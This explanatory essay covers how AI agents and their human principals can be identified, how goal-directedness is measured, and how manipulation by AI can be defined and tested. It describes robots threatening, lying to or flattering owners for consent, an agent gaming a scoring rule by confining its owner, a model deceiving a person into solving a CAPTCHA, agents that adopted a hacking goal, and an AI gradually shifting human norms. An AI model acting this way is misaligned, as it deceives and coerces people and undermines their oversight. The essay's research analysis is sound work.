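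Kenton and colleagues think that a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include the creation process, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. That makes sense for an investigator who wants to know what a product is for. It would be a mistake in an impact penalty that exempts responses. The nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the cars are pink would, if they follow a fixed program, go on copying even if every new copy dissolved at once. By themselves they count as a mechanism, which is the right answer. But the painting AI that made them would have designed them differently in a world where copying had other effects. If the test included their maker, the copying would count as a response and the penalty would exempt it. (Machines able to find new ways of getting material when the old ones failed would pass the test unaided, which brings back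 the loophole for subagents.)

An agent that tracks only the devices in its world, and not their makers, can miss slower responses. A burglar alarm that the robot sets off tonight is only a device, but if the robot sets off the same model every night, the manufacturer may respond by changing the sensor next month.

It can be unclear when many people, such as those in a company, count as one responder. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a group as a single agent if a simpler model, with one decision-maker in place of many, still predicts what happens when somebody intervenes. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, and each country voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels as if each country were one agent with its own goal.

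| How each country votes | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when assuming that nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first two rules, the countries behaved much like single agents. When a random citizen decided, treating the country as an agent gave worse predictions than ignoring the change. By the same reasoning, a robot could treat a firm with settled procedures as one responder, but should model the staff individually in a firm where whoever answers the phone decides.

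Someone who examines a system's parts separately can also miss what the whole is pursuing. In a common type of learning program, an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will rate highly, and the critic is trained only to predict the reward accurately. Neither part aims at the reward, yet Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, the pair behaves like one agent that maximises it.

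An AI assistant causes the opposite difficulty, because the procedure can merge it with the person it serves. When Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a game in which a human and a robot share the same goal but only the human knows exactly what it is, the procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. So if a customer's assistant cancels a paint job, the test can show that something adapted to the news about the paint, but not whether the customer chose to cancel or has even heard about it. An AI agent may also have a goal that no human chose. *Math for AI safety* points to an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They got that goal from another AI agent.

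### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model of a mouse and its cheese can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in only one of the two drawings.

Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), works in ordinary causal models and gives a score instead of a yes or no. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options,

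MEG = max over m of E[log m(choice | what the system observes) − log(1/n)]

Each m is a model of something that pursues the goal with a given level of skill and is otherwise as random as that level allows. E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score the same, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that moved at random, or whose choices couldn't affect the cheese, would score 0.

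The score depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues measured agents that walked optimally to a target on a windy grid beside a cliff. Widening the target from one square to two cut the score from 37.8 to 21.4, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it.

MEG and the adaptation test give different results for some of the borderline cases. A thermostat that always makes the best choice for keeping a room warm gets the maximum MEG score, with no need to consider its designers. The lucky rock also gets the maximum score if the model includes other sizes that the rock might have been, because MEG measures behaviour in the world as it is. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict a system's behaviour well in familiar conditions but fail to in new ones. They suggest that testing behaviour under interventions, as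 Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from spurious ones.

An agent could exploit the rule that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. If a robot exempted the responses of whatever scored highly and treated everything else as a device, then locking its owner in the garage would lower the owner's score for everything outside, even though the owner still wanted the same things. The adaptation test has the same weakness, because people stop adapting to changes in a choice's consequences once the choice has no consequences.

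Both methods also require experiments. MEG can't be calculated from passive observation, because somebody has to try different policies in the environment. To test whether an owner's call was a decision, a robot might have to divert the firm's telephone line and see whether the owner still rang. Designers wanted to prevent this kind of interference. A simulation would avoid it, but only if the robot already had a good model of the owner.

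### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Almost anything can be described as having a goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that, within their framework, every system that takes inputs and gives outputs behaves as if it had some beliefs and some goal, although these may be trivial. Jørgensen and colleagues add that anything counts as a perfectly rational agent if its goal gives every outcome the same value. Such a goal fits any behaviour, so it can't be used to predict what the agent will do.

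Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that one can measure agency only relative to a set of prior choices, which they call a reference frame. These choices settle where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without a limit on which goals are meaningful, even a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. Kenton and colleagues accept part of this and say that their results depend on which variables the model contains. If a robot's model had no variable for the owner's decision to ring the firm, the procedure could label the ringing telephone as the decision.

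Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse just wandering can behave identically. If there is cheese, the mouse's path may still not reveal whether it wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. With two mice, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. People and a robot that respond to each other would pose the same problem.

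Looking inside a system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another network to tell from the weights which task each had learned, but it did no better than chance. They tested only the raw weights of very simple networks, so the result doesn't rule out better methods for larger ones. Behaviour is limited evidence too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems grow more capable, because a system with other goals may behave well when that is useful to it.

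A designer can still use the tests despite these objections, because a designer needs an answer for a particular purpose and can choose the frame to suit it. For an impact penalty, the frame could cover responses within days and leave out the makers of machines. But the designer has to fix the frame in advance, because an agent that could choose its own variables might choose ones under which its victims counted as devices or its nanomachines as responders.

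### Agents, people and people in charge

Even a perfect test for agency would not be enough to identify people. A mouse would pass it, as would a company or a chess program that replans whenever the rules change. A sleeping owner and an unconscious patient don't respond to anything at the time, but a robot still shouldn't treat them as objects. An agent would need other evidence, such as bodies, faces, voices and records. It would also need to trace messages from software back to any human decision behind them.

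Agency also doesn't give anyone the authority to correct a robot. The word is misleading here because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes, it means different things in computer science and in law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a legal agent acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control, after both have agreed to this. A customer's assistant that tells the robot to stop painting may adapt perfectly to everything the robot does, but the robot still has to find out whether the customer authorised the assistant, whether that permission covers cancelling the job, and whether the customer has any say over this car.

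None of this can be judged from how well something adapts. A thief who takes over the robot's controls might respond to its movements more skilfully than the operator does. Authority depends on past agreements, so the robot would need a record of who may give which orders and a way to check who is giving them. The digital signatures in the shutdown tests met part of this need, but a signature shows only that somebody used the operator's key. The thief may have stolen the key or may be forcing the operator to use it.

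## Can a free response be told from a manipulated one?

The robot itself could also trick or frighten an operator into giving an order. Any rule that exempts human responses needs a way to exclude those the agent manipulated. Otherwise it will have the same flaw as Turner's scheme, which couldn't tell a person forced to break a vase at gunpoint from one who chooses to break it. Correction and feedback need the same test, because a stop order from a frightened operator or praise from a flattered inspector reveals little about what that person wants.

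Suppose a painting robot needs permission to paint a grey car pink, and the owner would rather keep it grey. The robot could get a yes with any of these remarks:

- A threat: it will scratch the car if the owner refuses (and it means this).
- A lie: the pink will wash off in a week.
- Flattery: only someone with the owner's style could carry off a pink car.
- An honest warning: the grey paint is flaking, and the metal will rust without a new coat.
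- A selective truth: thieves rarely steal pink cars. The robot leaves out that buyers rarely want them either.

Most people would call the owner's consent free after the warning but not after the threat or the lie, and many would also object to the flattery and the selective truth. "Manipulation" usually means getting a response by means the person could not fairly weigh or would reject, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. Many class threats as coercion instead, so an exemption for free responses has to exclude both manipulation and coercion.

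### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

The robot might try to infer what the owner wants from what the owner does, then check whether saying yes serves that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't work without further assumptions. They describe a person by a goal, R, and a planner, p, which is the whole process (biases included) that turns the goal into behaviour:

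π = p(R)

An observer sees only the behaviour, π. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. More observation doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to people whose preferences an agent has overridden, by anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. Suppose the owner keeps the car grey if left alone, but buys pink paint after the robot operates on the owner's brain. Two possible planners and two possible goals give four explanations of this behavior.

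| How the owner decides | What the owner wants | Fits the behaviour? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rationally | Grey before the operation, pink after it | Yes | The owner came to want pink |
| Rationally before the operation, as the robot dictates after it | Grey before, pink after | Yes | The robot took control, but happened to dictate what the owner now wants |
| Rationally before the operation, as the robot dictates after it | Always grey | Yes | The robot overrode the owner |
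| Always rationally | Always grey | No | The owner would still have chosen grey |

The three explanations that fit predict exactly the same behaviour, so nothing the owner does can show that the robot overrode them.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Some of the simplest explanations of any human behaviour are absurd, such as that the person has no goal, or that their only goal is to behave in exactly this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than these, because they have to specify each human bias and how strong it is. Even a sensible explanation is about as complex as one in which the person wants the opposite of what everyone supposes and is terrible at getting it.

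Choosing between the explanations therefore requires what they call normative assumptions, which can't come from observation. A designer could assume, for example, that a goal which appears during brain surgery isn't the patient's own. People must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

Looking inside the decision process might also help. In another of their examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game with Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better than his, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. She wants the money if her brain estimates her odds from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, and she wants to flatter Bob if it estimates them from his manner and calls when they are below 50%. But an observer would first have to know which signals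 in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

Once designers have settled on a goal R for the person, they can define overriding by regret:

regret(a) = max_b V_R(b) − V_R(a)

V_R(a) is how well things turn out, measured by R, if the agent does a and the person responds, and b ranges over everything else the agent could have done. An action overrides the person if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. If a grey car is worth 10 to the owner and a pink one 4, the threat has a regret of 6, because the owner would have kept the grey car if the robot had said nothing. But the formula treats saying nothing like any other action, so a robot that keeps quiet when the grey paint is about to flake off may also cause high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that an agent would count as overriding people whenever it failed to make them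 perfectly rational.

A reasonable assumption about the goal may not protect people if the agent is slightly unsure of it. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the owner's original goal is the real one, but can score only 20 points out of 100 on it. It could instead give the owner a new goal that is easy to satisfy completely, which would lower its score on the original goal to 18. If there is a 5% chance that the new goal is the real one, overriding the owner has an expected score of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 18 = 22.1 points, which is more than 20.

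### Judging the influencer

An alternative is to look at the source of the influence. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four elements that definitions of manipulation draw on, and find problems with each: an incentive to influence people, an intent to do so, covertness and harm.

By the graphical test for control incentives, the robot has an incentive to make all five remarks, because each gets it a yes. A program that chooses maths exercises also has an incentive to change what its pupils believe, and would be useless otherwise. An incentive isn't necessary for manipulation either, since language models can also learn to manipulate by imitating text.

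Intent is narrower. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends to do something if one can understand it as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective, which excludes a robot that tries out flattery at random during training. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward and colleagues define intended outcomes more precisely, as those that give an agent a reason to choose its policy. Suppose an algorithm would do best if its user fell asleep in front of a video, but can't affect whether that happens. Under an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the algorithm would intend the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues argue that this definition has the cases reversed.

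The adaptation test could provide evidence of intent. If the robot stops flattering owners once flattery no longer gets their permission, it was probably flattering them to get it. But a robot may also give an honest warning to get permission, so intent doesn't separate good influence from bad.

Deception is a more specific charge. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, reports that Ward and colleagues define it as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't hold. This covers the lie, and also the selective truth if the robot meant the owner to conclude that a pink car would be a good investment, but it doesn't cover a sincere threat. Tarsney mainly objects that it is hard to establish what an AI system believes or intends, and that a system able to talk people into harmful choices is dangerous whatever its internal state.

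Lawyers have ways around this difficulty. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could attribute an intention to an AI based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects resembles negligence law and may be a good way to decide whether the robot's manufacturer should pay compensation, but it doesn't identify which foreseeable effects on people are improper.

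Covertness distinguishes the warning from the lie. Carroll and colleagues argue that manipulation has to be at least partly hidden, because a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman object in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that guilt trips are manipulative without being hidden. Tarsney makes the same point about advertising. An owner may see that the robot is flattering them and still feel pleased enough to say yes.

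### Bypassing a person's reasoning

Another approach is to ask what happened in the person's mind. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tested whether people excuse a manipulated person because of bypassing. Bypassing happens when someone's actions don't depend on their own beliefs, desires and deliberation in the normal way.

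Across seven experiments, Murray and Lombrozo had participants read about chains of events that ended in a death, and varied what set the chain off. In one, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks a table into another man, who falls and dies. In a matching version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee and the splash provokes the businessman. Participants rated how far the businessman caused the death, acted of his own free will and deserved blame.

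| Experiment | One version | The version it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An animal, object or robot | A person who plans the death and bypasses the other person's reasoning |
| 2 | An animal, object or robot | A person who acts by accident |
| 3 | A person who acts by accident | A person who acts on purpose but foresees none of the effects |
| 4 | A person who foresees none of the effects | A person who foresees what the other will do |
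| 5 | A person who foresees what the other will do | A person who also intends it |
| 6 | A person who foresees the death | A person who intends it, and brings it about by changing the other's surroundings |
| 7 | A person who changes the other's surroundings | A person who bypasses the other's reasoning |

The experiments varied the other person's state of mind in a similar way. Manipulation lowered people's ratings of the manipulated person's responsibility, and bypassing lowered them most. Other features, including any intentional influence on the other person, also affected the ratings, but Murray and Lombrozo suspect that some of these effects have little to do with manipulation itself.

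These results support excluding responses to drugs and mind control from an exemption, because people don't regard them as fully the person's own. The robot's remarks are harder to classify. A threat doesn't bypass reasoning, since the owner correctly concludes that a pink car is better than a scratched one. A lie leaves the owner's reasoning intact but gives it a false premise. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) nevertheless holds that deception always circumvents rational decision-making. One of its examples is a language model that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by pretending to be a human with poor eyesight.

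Some acceptable influence also bypasses reasoning. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may give smokers no new information. Tarsney adds that people may act on a trustworthy source's advice without deliberating.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues that people call an act manipulated when they trace it to somebody else's free will, and free when they trace it no further than the person who acted. But everyone's desires have earlier causes, such as hunger or upbringing. An AI that could model those causes in detail would find no point at which a person's will begins, so the distinction might stop guiding its plans. A commenter replied that any general intelligence has to break problems into parts, and that the processes working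 on different parts must somehow avoid overwriting one another's goals. If so, there may be a natural notion of non-manipulation that nobody has written down yet. Byrnes answered that human minds don't divide into separate parts like this.

### What an informed person would endorse

Tarsney proposes judging the result of influence instead of the process. A person is in "semi-ideal conditions" for a choice if they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and had enough time to think about it. A statement is manipulative if it tends to lead a person to choose an option they would consider, in those conditions, worse than the one they would otherwise have chosen. It is deceptive about a question if it tends to move their beliefs about that question further from the ones they would endorse in those conditions.

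Suppose the owner thinks there is a 60% chance that pink paint would lower the car's price, and would settle on 70% after looking into it. A remark that lowers the estimate to 50% is deceptive, and so is one that frightens the owner into saying 95%, even if every word is true. This criterion handles selective truth better than the others because it doesn't require finding a false statement or a hidden motive.

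Tarsney doesn't assume that people in these conditions reason well. An AI that aimed to give people the beliefs they ought to have might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that they reached the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney wants to rule out this paternalism and to set conditions that experimenters could approximately create. Byrnes considers a more demanding standard, in which people have unlimited time to reflect, but wonders whether the result would be well defined and whether some people would go mad.

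In principle, researchers could measure what people choose without the AI, after hearing from it, and after studying the question properly. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and so suggests training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add the missing context.

However, this definition doesn't handle threats well, because it depends on what the person would endorse in their actual circumstances. After a sincere threat, a fully informed owner would still agree that saying yes is the better choice. An earlier definition by Kenton and colleagues, which Tarsney discusses, covers threats separately by including pressure from an agent that will impose a bad consequence on anyone who refuses. But a painter who won't start work without a deposit does this too. To tell the two apart, the designers need to decide what the owner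 is entitled to.

### Where the person was already heading

Designers could also ask whether the agent moved people's preferences away from their natural course. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and colleagues, estimates how users' preferences would change if a recommender chose items at random. It treats these "natural preference shifts" as safe. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar default in their simulations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will also penalize some harmless recommenders.

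The natural course may not be good, and Carroll and colleagues ask what designers should do if users would have become more polarized without the system. They also ask what "without the system" means, since users might otherwise see posts in date order, use a competitor's service or go offline.

For an agent that talks to people, the simplest comparison is between what they want after it acts and what they would want if it did nothing. Byrnes reports that Max Harms suggested penalizing any difference between the two as a stopgap, but admitted that this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objects that plain facts can also change what people want. The penalty would also discourage the AI from protecting people against manipulation by someone else, because that protection would change what they came to want.

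Comparing choices instead of preferences hardly changes how the honest warning is judged, because the warning changes the owner's choice as surely as the lie does. The table shows which remarks would count against the robot under each criterion, assuming that the robot wants the owner to say yes and that a pink car is a bad choice unless the old paint is failing.

| Criterion | Threat | Lie | Flattery | Honest warning | Selective truth |
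|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot intends to influence the owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The influence is covert | No | Yes | If unnoticed | No | Yes |
| It bypasses the owner's reasoning | No | Disputed | Perhaps | No | No |
| An informed owner would think the choice worse | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The choice departs from its natural course | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Combining informed endorsement with a separate rule against threats comes closest to most people's judgement. It would still exempt a lie that led the owner to a choice they would have endorsed anyway, such as a false story about rust when the paint was failing for another reason.

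### How recent tests measure manipulation

Recent definitions tend to combine these criteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding in order to achieve a goal, and contrasts it with honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" a new belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes exploiting weaknesses in people's judgement, often covertly.

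Testers need something they can observe. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o a hidden objective to steer people towards a harmful option, so they didn't have to detect a motive. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, leaves intent out of its definition of deception because a transcript doesn't reveal it. Auditors compare what a system conveys with a set of reference facts. They would catch the robot's lie about washable paint but might pass its accurate remark about thieves.

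*CogManip* (2026) provides rules for spotting 15 manipulation strategies, some of which compare a model's written reasoning with its reply. Under one of these rules, a model fabricates if its reasoning contains no solid evidence but its reply gives specific false data. Expressions such as "must act immediately" count as signs of false urgency. A robot that had just discovered poisonous fumes might say the same thing, so an evaluator would also need to know whether the danger was real.

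The largest of these tests, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), measured both what a model did and how people responded. The paper defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and counts it as a harm in itself, whether or not it works. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

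The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants read cards that argued for one side. Others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their minds. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

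In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques when its instructions called for them, and 8.8% did when they didn't. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's views on policy, and both did better than the cards. On investments, the instructions to manipulate helped the model strengthen people's existing views but not reverse them. On supplements, they helped it reverse people's views. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's minds, while casting doubt on their surroundings was associated with more. (These were exploratory correlations, without a correction for the number of comparisons.)

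The results suggest that counting suspicious techniques is a poor way to tell whether an influence will succeed. They don't show how many participants responded freely. Every group, including the people who read the cards, received one-sided information, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selective truth.

### Asking people to judge

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to find the manipulative replies, and checked its labels against thousands from people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier proposed a similar approach to side effects in general, in a discussion with Yudkowsky about low-impact agents. The agent he described would avoid a change if it predicted that a person, when asked, would call the change problematic. For human responses, the agent would predict which ways of getting someone's agreement people would object to.

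Christiano argued that such an agent would do no worse than one with a hand-written measure of impact. Suppose it can't learn what makes a change important but can learn what makes one big. If 1% of big changes are important, it can at least treat every big change as having a 1% chance of being important. An agent that predicted people's objections poorly would have a long list of things they might object to, and its designers could make it cautious about all of them.

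Yudkowsky doubted that people could check enough of such a list. Ten checkers who each manage 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day get through 440 items, so they would miss a catastrophic plan that the agent ranked 1,000th. Yudkowsky also expected predictions learned from simple plans to fail on cleverer ones, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. Christiano recognized the danger, particularly from plans that an agent had optimized to look harmless, but didn't see why a measure written by hand would be more reliable. Yudkowsky replied that designers who understood exactly what the agent had learned could be more confident about how it would behave when it gained new options.

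Christiano's approach requires the agent to learn what people value, so it gives up on finding a distinction that doesn't depend on values. This may be a smaller loss for manipulation than for side effects in general, because nearly every criterion that separates the warning from the flattery already depends on what a person would accept. Criteria that don't depend on this, such as intent, fail to separate the two.

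A more serious problem is that an agent can influence the people whose judgement it predicts. Byrnes worries about an AI that wants to follow people's norms but also wants something else. It could shift the norms gradually, with each step acceptable by the standards of the day, and think it was giving helpful advice. Asking people afterwards wouldn't expose this, because someone who has been brainwashed may be glad of it.

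Designers also cannot always solve the problem with path-specific objectives, which would make the agent indifferent to what people end up thinking. Byrnes wants AI to explain difficult and unwelcome truths, and doubts that it can do so without caring whether its listeners understand. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and tries another explanation, which means planning to change what the pupil believes.

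People can, however, judge a method of influence before they know where it will lead. An owner could agree in advance that the robot may report faults in the paint but may not use flattery, without knowing which colour either method would favour. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a social media company could similarly ask users how much time they want to spend on its service next month and have its recommender follow the answer. They note that the company may not want to honour an answer that costs it money. An agent trying to get the owner to say yes would also have reason to find methods that nobody had thought to ask the owner about.
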